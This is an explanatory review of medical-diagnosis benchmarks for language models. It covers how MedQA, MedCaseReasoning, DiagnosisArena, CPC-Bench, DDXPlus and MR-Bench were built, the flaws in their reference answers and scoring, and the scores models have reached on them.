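Many MedQA questions ask for something other than a diagnosis. One describes a 57-year-old man with a wasted right forearm and a stiff right leg, which points to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The correct answer is a mutation in the SOD1 gene, so a doctor who recognised ALS but had forgotten the gene could get the question wrong. Other questions ask about treatments or tests, and some don't involve a patient at all, so a MedQA score does not show how often a model diagnoses patients correctly.

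MedQA also has faults. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found errors in its answer key and many questions that refer to an image the dataset doesn't include.

### From case report to test question

Doctors publish case reports to tell colleagues about patients they found instructive, often those with rare diseases. The reports are plentiful and describe real people, but they usually name the disease in the title and discuss it throughout. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they turned such reports into questions.

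They began with 98,994 case reports published between January 2005 and April 2025, taken from PubMed Central, the archive that TREC had used. They kept only the 28,313 containing the word "differential". This filter is crude, since an author can weigh several diagnoses without using the word, but it is an easy way to find authors who explain their reasoning.

Next, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each report as a teaching case in the style of the Boston conferences. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to include only what the doctors knew before they had a working list of diagnoses, to leave out anything that stated or hinted at the answer, and to invent nothing. The hardest part was deciding where to end the case. If someone had published a report on the woman in topic 5, it would presumably go on to describe the CT scan and the clot, so the case would have to end after the D-dimer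 result and before the scan.

The model also extracted the reference diagnosis, which had to be the name of a single disease with no adjectives. For topic 5 that would be "pulmonary embolism", without the size of the clot or its likely origin in the calf. A bare name is easier to grade but omits detail that could matter to the patient.

Separately, o4-mini rated the original reports. Wu and colleagues dropped those that had major gaps in the patient's story, considered fewer than two plausible diagnoses or never stated a final one, which left 19,428 reports. They then gave each rewritten case and its source to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to catch mistakes o4-mini might have missed in its own work. Gemini checked for invented details, cases that revealed the diagnosis and cases with too little information to reach it. The team removed every flagged case, about a quarter of the total, leaving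 14,489.

The team discarded 85 percent of the reports, most of them in the word search, so some of those may have been suitable. From the rest, the team chose 897 cases for testing, all rated highly for the reasoning they required and for how clearly the authors had explained it.

Four physicians then checked a random 100 cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98 percent. In 92 percent, the diagnosis was faithful to the article and a reader could reasonably infer it from the case. If the test set has the same error rate, about 70 of its 897 questions are flawed, and even a perfect diagnostician would score only a little over 90 percent.

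The full example that Wu and colleagues print seems to be one of the unfair cases. A 47-year-old woman has a small breast lump, found on a screening mammogram. A needle biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, and she chooses to have the breast removed. The case stops there, but the reference diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a very rare tumour. The doctors identified it from how its cells looked under the microscope, which the case doesn't describe. A good doctor would answer "ductal carcinoma in situ" and be marked wrong. The two automatic checks should have caught this, and it is a little worrying that nobody noticed it when choosing an example.

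### Keeping only the hard cases

For *DiagnosisArena* (2025), Zhu, Huang and colleagues started with 4,175 case reports from ten leading medical journals, including JAMA and the NEJM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, divided each report into the patient's story, the physical examination, the test results and the final diagnosis. Three other models then tried every case twice, and if any of them got it right even once, the team removed the case as too easy. The team also required six models to agree that the case contained enough clues to support the diagnosis.

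This left 1,783 cases. The team ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, eight times on each case and dropped those where its answers did not converge on a relevant diagnosis. Physicians removed others with missing information or an ambiguous answer. The final set has 1,113 cases, 27 percent of the original number.

The difficulty filter makes some of the results hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.66 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and take this as evidence that explicit reasoning helps. But V3 was one of the three models used to remove easy cases. Every case it had solved was removed, so it was bound to score badly, while R1 had helped to choose cases on which it could get close to the answer. Reasoning probably helps, but this comparison overstates the benefit.

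Trying to prevent leaks can also remove information that the doctors had. Zhu and colleagues told the model that extracted the cases to delete any disease that the doctors named or suspected. In one case, a 78-year-old man has a painful ulcer on his penis and had a raised white cell count and swollen lymph nodes nine years earlier. The reference diagnosis is Richter's transformation, in which chronic lymphocytic leukaemia turns into a fast-growing lymphoma. The man's doctors very likely knew that he had leukaemia, but the reader has to work that out before diagnosing the lymphoma. The odd phrase about his white cells looks like what remained after the model deleted the name of the disease.

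DiagnosisArena also gives the model all the test results at the start, so *Graph of States* (2026) converted it into an interactive task.

### The conferences in bulk

CPC-Bench is the largest attempt to use the Boston conferences. Buckley and colleagues collected all 7,102 conferences that the NEJM published between October 1923 and February 2025. The pre-1945 ones existed only as page images, which a model had to convert into text. The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. Most come from the conferences, but one task uses the journal's Image Challenge, a separate series of picture quizzes.

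| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | The case up to the expert's discussion | Ten ranked diagnoses | 377 cases |
| Testing plan | The same text | The next tests or treatment | 377 cases |
| Literature search | A passage with a citation removed | Ten ranked guesses at the citation | 5,286 questions |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | The case in up to five instalments | Ten ranked diagnoses after each | 377 cases |
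| Question answering | A question about a case, with five options | One letter | 18,600 questions |
| Clinical reasoning | The case | Ten diagnoses with evidence for and against each | 377 cases |
| Information omission | The case without its normal findings | Ten ranked diagnoses | 377 cases |
| Visual question answering | A question about a conference image, with five options | One letter | 19,786 questions |
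| Visual differential diagnosis | Only the images and tables | Ten ranked diagnoses | 356 cases |
| Image Challenge | An image, usually with a short vignette, and five options | One letter | 1,021 questions |

The benchmark tests diagnosis less than a reader would assume from its headline numbers. About 80 percent of the questions are multiple-choice items that o4-mini wrote from the text and picture captions of the conferences. The open diagnostic tasks use at most 377 cases, all from 2015 or later. No task uses a conference from before 1980, so the questions come from about 2,000 of the 7,102 conferences.

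Ten physicians annotated 20 cases each, with two physicians on every case, so together they covered about 100. They divided each case into events, such as the patient's months at home before admission, and labelled the investigations as abnormal or explicitly normal. Buckley and colleagues used these labels to develop and check a process based on o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, and this process annotated the remaining cases. The instalments in the touchpoints task and the deletions in the omission task depend on these annotations.

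Two physicians also checked 50 multiple-choice questions about text and 50 about images. They judged one text question invalid. Among the image questions, one had two correct answers and two were trivial, such as counting the arrows in a picture. These are good results, but with one bad question in a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

The questions used to rank models are private. Buckley and colleagues plan to release a separate public set based on 100 cases.

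### Patients generated by a program

Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) avoided the shortage of real cases by generating about 1.3 million synthetic patients for *DDXPlus*. Their program picks each patient's age and sex using census figures for New York State, then a disease, and finally the symptoms and medical history. The other probabilities come from a company's database compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. All 49 diseases in DDXPlus belong to a group associated with coughs, sore throats and breathing problems.

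A generated patient is a set of facts with no story. The woman in topic 5 might become "female, 56, short of breath, pain in the calf, recent surgery". The program also chooses most symptoms independently once it has chosen the disease:

P(symptoms | disease, age, sex) = P(symptom 1 | disease, age, sex) × P(symptom 2 | disease, age, sex) × …

Suppose half of all patients with a clot have a painful calf and half have a swollen one. In reality these would usually be the same people. The formula treats the two symptoms as independent, so only a quarter of patients have both, a quarter have neither, and half have one without the other. The program accounts for one symptom depending on another where the database records it, but otherwise it can produce combinations that a doctor would rarely see.

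DDXPlus is unusual in including a full differential diagnosis for every patient. A rule-based program from the same company produced these lists using the same database. The team discarded any patient whose list did not include the disease the patient was supposed to have. Those patients may have had too few symptoms, or the program may have been wrong. As a result, an older program could list the correct disease as a possibility for every remaining patient. Zhu and colleagues chose cases for DiagnosisArena in nearly the opposite way.

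The official DDXPlus test set is a tenth of the dataset, or about 130,000 patients, and running a large language model on all of them is expensive. To save money, *H-DDx* (2025) used a sample of 730 that kept the diseases in their original proportions. A DDXPlus score therefore depends partly on which patients the testers sampled.

### Hospital records

Ren and colleagues went back to the kind of source TREC used in 2016. Their MR-Bench consists of 1,000 hospital admissions, 250 from each of four periods, taken from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database.

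Even these cases needed heavy editing. GPT-4o shortened the official names of the diagnoses and extracted the history of the present illness, earlier illnesses, allergies, and medications on arrival from the notes. Ren and colleagues also removed rare diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The model being tested receives a summary with little of the shorthand that made the TREC notes difficult.

In MR-Bench, the model also sees the diagnoses. One task hides part of the patient's prescription list, and the model must choose which of eight options belongs there. In the other, it must identify which procedures the patient had. If the woman in topic 5 were in MR-Bench, the model would see "pulmonary embolism" and might have to pick out heparin, a blood thinner. This is useful to test, but it measures knowledge of treatment rather than diagnosis. The answer counted as correct is whatever the hospital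 did, which may not have been the only reasonable choice.

### What the editing changes

This editing makes a case easier in one respect, because someone has already decided which facts matter. Buckley and colleagues measured part of this effect by revealing the conferences in instalments. After the first instalment, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, included the correct diagnosis in its list in 27 percent of cases. By the fifth, this had risen by 28 percentage points. The later instalments contain the results of scans and blood tests, which the model received without having to choose the tests.

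Normal findings seem to help much less. A sentence such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" hints at what the doctors suspected, because it shows they thought swollen lymph nodes were worth looking for. But when Buckley and colleagues removed such findings, the share of cases in which a model's first diagnosis was correct fell by only two or three percentage points.

In one respect, published cases are much harder than those seen in ordinary practice, because editors prefer unusual diseases. About half of the cases that Eickhoff and colleagues collected were infections, many of them uncommon in a Boston hospital. DiagnosisArena is made harder still by removing cases that were easy for three models.

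Test questions taken from journal case reports penalise models for starting with the more common explanation, which doctors generally should do. One DiagnosisArena case describes a man in his sixties with palpitations, whose scans show a thin strand moving just below the aortic valve. The answer is accessory mitral valve tissue, a leftover piece of heart valve. Of the eight models whose answers Zhu and colleagues print, only o3-mini put this first. Most of the others put benign growths first, and Zhu and colleagues blame DeepSeek-R1's failure on relying too much on common diseases. They may be right about this patient, but his case was published in a journal because the more common explanation was wrong.

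DDXPlus shows how large the distortion can be. It generates patients with each disease according to the disease's yearly rate, but raises every rate below 10 percent to 10 percent and lowers every rate above 100 percent to 100 percent. Without the upper limit, colds, viral sore throats and anaemia would have made up more than half of the patients, and without the lower limit some diseases would hardly have appeared.

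Suppose that a cold strikes everyone once a year and a rare lung disease strikes one person in 10,000, and that a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely with the lung disease as with the cold. In reality the odds are

lung disease : cold = (0.0001 × 10) : (1 × 1) = 1 : 1,000

so a cold is overwhelmingly more likely. In DDXPlus the program generates the lung disease as though it struck one person in ten, and the odds become

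lung disease : cold = (0.1 × 10) : (1 × 1) = 1 : 1

The symptoms are the same, but the best answer is now only about 50% likely to be right, instead of nearly certain. A model well suited to family practice would do worse on this test than one that overestimates the probability of rare diseases a thousandfold. The makers had a good reason for the limits, since a test in which most patients have a cold would barely measure how well a model diagnoses other diseases, but the resulting score doesn't estimate accuracy in practice.

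### One patient in two formats

Whether a question is multiple-choice or open can matter as much as which patient it describes. An open version of topic 5 would present the woman's case and ask for the five most likely diagnoses. The model would have to name pulmonary embolism without being given it as an option, and rank it against the other diagnoses.

An exam might instead offer pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart failure and a collapsed lung. The model then doesn't have to generate the diagnosis. It can compare each option with the case and choose pulmonary embolism, the only one that readily explains the sore calf. The question would be harder if the options were pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, deep vein thrombosis and pneumonia after surgery. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on the wrong options, which don't come from the patient's case.

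DiagnosisArena allows a direct comparison because Zhu and colleagues made open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same cases. They took the wrong options for the multiple-choice version from models' partly correct answers. In the case of the man with the ulcer, the options are leukaemia, two descriptions of lymphoma, and the full reference diagnosis, which is the longest option and the only one that mentions an ulcer.

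OpenAI's o1 scored 31.09 percent on the open questions and 61.90 percent on the multiple-choice ones. Baichuan-M1-14B, a much weaker model, went from below 10 percent to 58.31 percent. Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If a model knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score would be

k + (1 − k) / 4

This gives 48 percent for o1 (0.31 + 0.69/4) and at most 33 percent for Baichuan. Both models scored far higher, so the options must have helped them recognise a diagnosis they had not produced, or rule out the others.

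The multiple-choice format also made the two models look about equally good at diagnosis. On the open questions, o1 was right more than three times as often as the other model, but with options it was less than four percentage points ahead. This may overstate the format's general effect, because many of the wrong options were o1's own mistakes, which it was especially likely to choose.

Open questions are not simply better, since grading them takes judgment. Ren and colleagues chose multiple choice for MR-Bench for that reason.

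### Scores in 2026

The newest scores available for the six benchmarks vary a good deal in age.

| Benchmark | Source of cases | Size | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (2020) | Licensing exams | 1,273 test questions | DeepSeek-V4 88.9%, GPT-5.0 87.4% (2026) |
| DDXPlus (2022) | Disease model | About 1.3 million patients | Depends on the sample drawn |
| MedCaseReasoning (2025) | Case reports | 897 test cases | GPT-5.0 55.0%, DeepSeek-V4 52.5% (2026) |
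| DiagnosisArena (2025) | Case reports | 1,113 cases | o3 51.1%, o1 31.1%, open questions (2025) |
| CPC-Bench (2025) | NEJM conferences | 47,648 questions | CaBot 81%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76%, o3 76%, text tasks (2025) |
| MR-Bench (2026) | Hospital records | 1,000 admissions | GPT-5 64.1%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 61.3% (2026) |

The 2026 scores for MedQA and MedCaseReasoning come from *MedGuideX*, in which Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a range of models with their own. Buckley and colleagues built CaBot by giving o3 a search engine for medical research, which accounts for part of CaBot's lead on CPC-Bench. In the literature search task, CaBot found the right citation in 54 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for o3 alone. The overall CPC-Bench score pools all the questions, so the 1,869 multiple-choice questions in the evaluation set count about five times as much as the 377 differential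 diagnoses.

MedQA no longer separates strong models. In 2020 the best program scored 36.7 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The two leaders in the table now differ by 19 questions out of 1,273, a gap that chance could easily produce. Differences in how researchers run the test now affect scores more than that. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models such as GPT-4o had already passed 90 percent, yet the newer GPT-5.0 scored 87.4 percent when Shen and colleagues tested it. The same study by Shen and colleagues reports only 48.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, well below some far smaller models that it beat on case reports. This looks more like a problem with the set-up than a lack of medical knowledge. Some researchers also use a version of MedQA with five options, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 20 percent.

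Training a model for exams can make it worse at other tasks. Ren and colleagues compared Google's MedGemma 4B with the general model it is based on. The medical model scored higher on MedQA (59.7 percent versus 46.2 percent) but lower on MR-Bench (26.9 percent versus 37.1 percent).

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on saturated tests. It reports results for ten models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3, on questions that physicians wrote in Chinese. Every model got between 311 and 318 of the 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines right. The models earned between 29 and 66 percent of the available points on 852 open questions about invented patients, and between 18 and 45 percent on 365 cases built around real laboratory reports, in which they had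 to notice the problem themselves.

These three sets differ in content and scoring as well as format, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so the fall in scores does not measure the effect of multiple choice alone. But the open questions clearly separate models that the guideline questions cannot. The two open sets also rank the models differently. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, came seventh on the invented patients and first on the laboratory reports.

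Among the older benchmarks, the two based on case reports, DiagnosisArena and MedCaseReasoning, had the most room for improvement when researchers last published scores. A current model might do considerably better. DiagnosisArena's best score dates from May 2025, and the newest OpenAI model that Shen and colleagues tested on MedCaseReasoning was GPT-5.0, although they used the later GPT-6.1 Sol to grade some of their other results. On MedCaseReasoning, though, the faulty cases should limit an accurate model to around 90 percent, and a score much above that would suggest that the model had learned to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes.

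## What counts as the correct diagnosis

Many of the mistakes a model could learn from a benchmark are in its reference diagnoses. For the woman in topic 5, the obvious reference is "pulmonary embolism", but careful doctors might prefer a broader or narrower name. Benchmark makers settle such questions, often without discussing them, when they choose the source of the reference diagnoses.

### Where reference diagnoses come from

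| Source | What it might be for topic 5 | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue or genetic proof | A clot found in the lung at autopsy | Experts read the same sample differently, or the finding did not cause the symptoms |
| Case author | The diagnosis in a published report | The author never confirmed it, or mentioned only the most interesting disease |
| Exam writer | The option marked correct | The writer slipped, medicine moved on, or another option fits as well |
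| Expert panel | What several doctors agree on | The doctors share a mistake, or the agreement hides a close vote |
| Discharge diagnosis | What the hospital's doctors wrote when she left | A test result arrived later, or nobody revised an early guess |
| Billing code | The code for pulmonary embolism | Staff choose codes for payment, and may leave out diseases or include things that are not diseases |

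Tissue evidence is the firmest of these, but a person still has to interpret it. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) describes patients whose samples seven pathologists had sorted into one of two diagnoses. All seven agreed on one patient, but they split four to three on another. A benchmark would list a single diagnosis for each patient, without showing that the pathologists were almost evenly divided on the second.

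The kind of evidence behind the correct diagnosis can also vary within a benchmark. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the last section of each conference that contained the word "diagnosis". This is a sensible rule for hundreds of cases, but the diagnosis may rest on a biopsy in one conference and on the doctors' judgment in another.

An expert panel is useful when no further test would settle the diagnosis. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes the usual procedure for medical images, where a group of doctors discuss a case until they reach a consensus. The paper treats this consensus as the best grade doctors can give and compares it with the grades of individual specialists. This is reasonable, although a panel that sees only the image can't discover anything the image doesn't show.

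Hospital records need more processing, which adds errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests whether programs can answer questions from the notes in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that Ren and colleagues used. The physician who designed the system checked its automatic scoring and found that 63 percent of the wrongly failed answers had failed because of an error in the reference answer.

### How specific the answer should be

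Someone writing a reference diagnosis for topic 5 could reasonably choose "venous thromboembolism", "pulmonary embolism" or "pulmonary embolism provoked by surgery". If an answer must state or imply everything in the reference to pass, all three phrases would pass against the first, two against the second, and only one against the third. The same answer could therefore pass or fail depending on how specific the reference is.

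The differences matter medically, though not equally. "Venous thromboembolism" applies whether or not a clot has reached her lungs, where it could kill her. "Provoked by surgery" affects how long she will need treatment, since doctors often stop blood thinners after a few months if an operation caused the clot but continue them if cancer did.

The longest phrase is also the one most likely to be false. Every pulmonary embolism provoked by surgery is a pulmonary embolism, and every pulmonary embolism is a venous thromboembolism, so

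P(provoked by surgery) ≤ P(pulmonary embolism) ≤ P(venous thromboembolism)

The woman had an operation, but she also spent two weeks in bed and probably has breast cancer. A scan could confirm the clot without showing which of these caused it. Very specific reference diagnoses in a benchmark therefore usually go beyond what the evidence can support.

Benchmarks can avoid judging each pair of phrases separately by sorting diagnoses into official categories and counting any answer in the right category as correct. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, show that this method can score answers badly. One common American system puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications in the same category, so a model could confuse them and still be marked correct, although this would be a serious mistake for a patient. The system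 also separates early chronic kidney disease from early kidney disease caused by high blood pressure, so a model that identified the kidney disease but had no way to determine its cause would be marked wrong.

*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer method. Software links each diagnosis to a standard entry in three catalogues of diseases, and a language model then judges how close the two entries are. This handles synonyms well, but a person still has to decide which distinctions matter. For example, a catalogue can list "pulmonary embolism" under "venous thromboembolism", but that doesn't determine whether the broader term should count as correct.

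For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), fifteen physicians checked questions and answers drawn from patient charts, with two physicians reviewing each. The team then examined 50 answers on which the two had disagreed and found that most of the disagreements came from how much detail each physician preferred and were unlikely to change the patient's care. The task was finding facts in a chart, so the proportion may differ for diagnosis, but the result suggests that some apparent errors in reference diagnoses are differences in preference.

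### Patients with more than one disease

The woman in topic 5 probably has at least three diagnoses: a clot in the lung, a clot in the leg and breast cancer. Unlike the INTERNIST-1 test, most recent benchmarks have only one reference diagnosis per patient. This works for published cases chosen for one unusual disease, but not for ordinary hospital patients.

Sarvari and Al-fagih tried to score all of a patient's diagnoses, using the billing codes from 1,000 random MIMIC-IV admissions as the reference. The patients had 14.4 codes each on average, and one had 39. They said they aimed to compare 18 language models, but their list of models tested has 21 entries, including several versions of GPT-4o.

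The records were a poor match for the codes. They contained no earlier diagnoses, medications, physical examinations or heart tracings, so nobody could have found an irregular heartbeat in them. Some codes, such as those for homelessness or a do-not-resuscitate order, weren't diseases at all. Sarvari and Al-fagih therefore had a second language model, the judge, go through the codes and sort them. A code was a hit if the tested model had named that disease or one closely related to it, and a miss if the model could have inferred it but didn't. The judge set aside the codes that the record didn't support. The score was

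hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, at 97.4 percent (5,767 hits and 154 misses). GPT-4.1 itself had 96.8 percent, and o4-mini had the lowest, at 91.8 percent.

These hit rates are very high for such sick patients, and much of that comes from the scoring method. When the judge scored Gemini, it excluded 8,482 of the 14,403 codes as impossible to infer, so the hits make up only 40 percent of all the hospital's codes. Many of the exclusions were surely right. But the number of diagnoses counted as possible to infer should depend only on the patients' records, and it varied with the model being scored, from 5,045 for o4-mini to 5,921 for Gemini. The judge seems to have been more likely to label a disease impossible to infer when the model had missed it. If all 5,921 had counted for o4-mini too, its hit rate would have been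 78 percent instead of 91.8 percent.

The scores also depended on which model was the judge. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave GPT-4.1 a hit rate of 99.8 percent, three percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 gave itself. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo accepted a model's mention of heart failure as a hit for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, because one can lead to the other. No clinician reviewed the judges' decisions in this study.

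The scoring also didn't penalise wrong diagnoses. Sarvari and Al-fagih didn't count them because a hospital may not bill for every disease a patient has, so an extra diagnosis might be correct. This is a real difficulty with billing codes, but without a penalty a model could list a dozen diseases for the woman in topic 5 and score perfectly as long as the coded ones were among them. The study is decent evidence that models can recognise common conditions in hospital data, since Gemini's most frequent correct diagnoses were heart failure, anaemia and diabetes. It provides little evidence of how often a doctor could trust a model's diagnosis.

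### When the case does not settle the answer

A reference diagnosis can be true of the patient even when the vignette doesn't give the reader enough information to choose it. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, describe a MedQA question about a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. She has a heart murmur that suggests a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The question asks what the cause is associated with, and the options include a missing piece of chromosome 22 and a mother who drank during pregnancy, both of which can lead to such a defect.

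The company that wrote the question later added that the girl's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure. This is a classic sign of low calcium, which points to the missing piece of chromosome. MedQA still has the old version, which doesn't include enough information to distinguish the two conditions, so even a model trained on everything known about both might have to guess.

The problem can arise even when no sentence is missing, because most real cases are uncertain before the decisive test. Suppose that 100 women have exactly the history and findings of topic 5, and that scans show a pulmonary embolism in 70 of them, pneumonia in 20 and something else in 10. The best answer from the text alone is pulmonary embolism, which is correct for 70 of the women. A benchmark that happened to use one of the 20 pneumonia cases would mark that answer wrong and reward a model that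 chose a less likely diagnosis.

For a whole benchmark, the highest score a reader could expect with one diagnosis per case is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability of the most likely diagnosis in the first case, given only the text, and so on through all n cases. A longer list of diagnoses raises this limit. For the 100 women, a list with both pulmonary embolism and pneumonia would contain the right answer 90 times. Unfortunately, nobody knows these probabilities for real benchmarks, so it's hard to tell how much of a model's failure rate is avoidable.

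In extreme cases, a benchmark could make "cannot be determined" the correct answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes this for questions that ask a model to calculate a medical score from patient notes that lack a required number. The idea is harder to apply to diagnosis. A doctor who can't be certain about the woman in topic 5 still has to decide whether to start treatment before the scan, and a model that declined to name a likely cause would be of little use.

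### When nobody finds out

Some patients never get a proven diagnosis. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, takes patients whose doctors could not explain their illness. Buckley and colleagues used its referral letters to test CaBot, their diagnostic system, this time built on GPT-5.4. They collected 84 letters, dropped 12 that were too short or had no diagnosis to compare with, and gave CaBot the other 72.

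The network had fully evaluated and diagnosed only 26 of these patients. The other 46 had only a suggested diagnosis based on a review of their medical records. A genetic counsellor compared CaBot's answers with whichever reference was available.

| | Diagnosed by the network (26) | Suggested from records (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Right broad category | 16 (62%) | 34 (74%) |
| Specific disease or gene anywhere in the list | 13 (50%) | 33 (72%) |
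| Specific disease or gene in first place | 12 (46%) | 21 (46%) |

CaBot identified the "working diagnosis" in 50 of the 72 cases, or 69 percent, counting matches on the broad category. This headline figure combines confirmed and unconfirmed diagnoses. CaBot was right for half of the confirmed patients, which measures its accuracy. For the others, the 72 percent match only measures its agreement with people who had also worked from records. If the records pointed towards the wrong gene, CaBot and those people could both be wrong.

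That may be why CaBot did better against the suggestions, but with so few patients the gap could also be due to chance. The patients might also differ, since a disease that a specialist can suggest from the records alone may be easier to recognise. CaBot put the reference first equally often in both groups.

The letters probably had a bigger influence. Some of them mentioned the disease, presumably because the referring doctor had considered it. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the disease, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31 percent), compared with 38 of the remaining 46 (83 percent). These are not the same 26 patients the network had diagnosed, since the results differ. Eight out of 26 is still impressive for patients whom other doctors had failed to diagnose, and it is a better guide than 69 percent to what CaBot can work out alone. The number of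 those eight with a confirmed diagnosis is not reported.

### Checking the MedQA answers

Exam questions ought to have the most reliable reference answers, because the person who wrote the case also chose the diagnosis. The most thorough check of MedQA is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which presents Google's Med-Gemini. At least three American physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions, judged the marked answer and reported any missing information. By the strictest standard, which required three physicians to agree unanimously, 3.8 percent of the questions lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9 percent probably had the wrong answer marked and 0.7 percent had more than one correct answer.

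The share of questions rejected depends heavily on the voting rule. It rose to as much as 20.9 percent when a majority was enough to reject a question. The true share of faulty questions is presumably somewhere between the figures from the two rules, because one mistaken physician can keep a bad question in when rejection must be unanimous, and two can remove a good question when a majority is enough.

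Some of the faults are obvious to anyone who reads the questions, such as the missing images that Ren and colleagues noticed. A practising physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) also found a MedQA question that referred to a missing summary. Others are hard to notice. Liu and colleagues describe a question about a woman with heartburn, a chronic cough and hands that hurt in winter. The original included a scan showing scarred lungs, which a reader needs to work out what is wrong with her oesophagus. The MedQA version doesn't mention a scan, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

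Liu and colleagues found this question by checking the 63 that OpenAI's o1 had got wrong against the question banks they came from. Fourteen lacked a figure and 12 were ambiguous in ways the question banks had since corrected, so 26 of the 63 errors, or 41 percent, were at least partly due to flaws in the benchmark. They didn't check the 1,210 questions that o1 got right, some of which must have the same flaws, so 26 is a minimum for the whole benchmark, although it describes o1's errors well.

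A much higher figure comes from *FindTheFlaws* (2025), where two clinicians answered each of 319 five-option MedQA questions. Neither clinician chose the answer marked correct on 97 of them, or 30 percent. The team had picked questions so that GPT-4 would get 80 percent of them wrong, so this figure is not an estimate for MedQA as a whole. Most of the clinicians worked in Britain, and the questions assume American practice.

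The clinicians had also read GPT-4's long and usually wrong explanations before answering. Partway through, the team told them that the model did badly on these questions. After that, the first clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with the marked answers 58 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. The other clinicians' rates of agreement didn't change noticeably. So in some of the 97 disagreements, the clinician had probably believed a fluent but wrong explanation.

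The newest audit, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), used no doctors. It ran twelve models on 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks, one of which asks about research abstracts instead of patients. All twelve models missed 107 of the questions, only 12 of which were from MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer in place of the published one. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then examined the published answers to these 107 questions, to 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and to 60 that every model got right. A question counted as faulty only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer, agreed that it was.

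The reviewers faulted 65 of the 107 questions, 60 of the 445 and none of the 60 easy ones. They judged the marked answer plainly wrong for only 22 of these 125 faulted questions. The rest were mostly ambiguous or had another answer that was just as good. A model may share mistakes with the models it is checking, so doctors should confirm these results. But the reviewers found no faults in the easy questions, which suggests that they weren't finding problems everywhere.

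Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude from the 107 questions that the highest attainable score is about 96.5 percent. This doesn't quite follow, because the reviewers upheld the marked answer on 42 of them. The models were probably wrong on those 42, and a better model could get them right.

### What wrong answers do to a score

If a share e of the reference diagnoses is wrong, a perfect diagnostician will disagree with those diagnoses and score about 1 − e. The physicians found that 2.9 percent of the labels in MedQA were wrong, so a perfect diagnostician would score about 97.1 percent on it.

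Real models are neither always right nor always in disagreement with a wrong reference. If a is a model's accuracy on the sound questions and m is how often it gives the marked answer on the faulty ones, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

For a perfect diagnostician, a is 1 and m is 0, which gives 1 − e again. But m can be large. Med-Gemini's score rose only from 91.1 to 91.8 percent when its makers removed the questions with missing information or wrong labels. If those questions made up about 6.7 percent of the test, the model must have given the marked answer on roughly four in five of them. Some would have been answerable without the missing figure. For the others, the model may have made the same mistake as the question writer, or the answer may have been in its training data.

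Faulty references also make good models look more alike than they are. If one model is right on 99 percent of the questions with correct references and another on 96 percent, the second makes four times as many mistakes on those questions. If 3 percent of all the references are wrong and neither model matches them, the models will score 96.0 and 93.1 percent, and the second will seem to make less than twice as many mistakes.

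MedQA scores are now high enough for faulty questions to matter. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking, stopped testing new models in April because scores had levelled off, with the top nine all between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. Faulty questions affect models' scores more than their ranking. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 faulty questions, every model gained two to three points and the order stayed the same, except that two tied DeepSeek models separated slightly.

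Corrections have been slow to spread. The question banks fixed many of their questions, but MedQA is a copy from 2020 and lacks any later fixes. As recently as October 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used all 1,273 questions with their original answers for its main results. This is defensible, because changing the test would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Reporting scores on both versions would solve the problem with almost no extra work.

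### One correct answer or several

Despite these faults, there is a good case for a single reference diagnosis. If a biopsy has settled what the patient had, the answer doesn't depend on who is grading or on which diagnosis is fashionable. Grading also takes little work, because one phrase per case is enough for any number of models. Most importantly, the reference is tied to what happened to the patient, which matters because a doctor who argues well for a wrong diagnosis may still give the wrong treatment.

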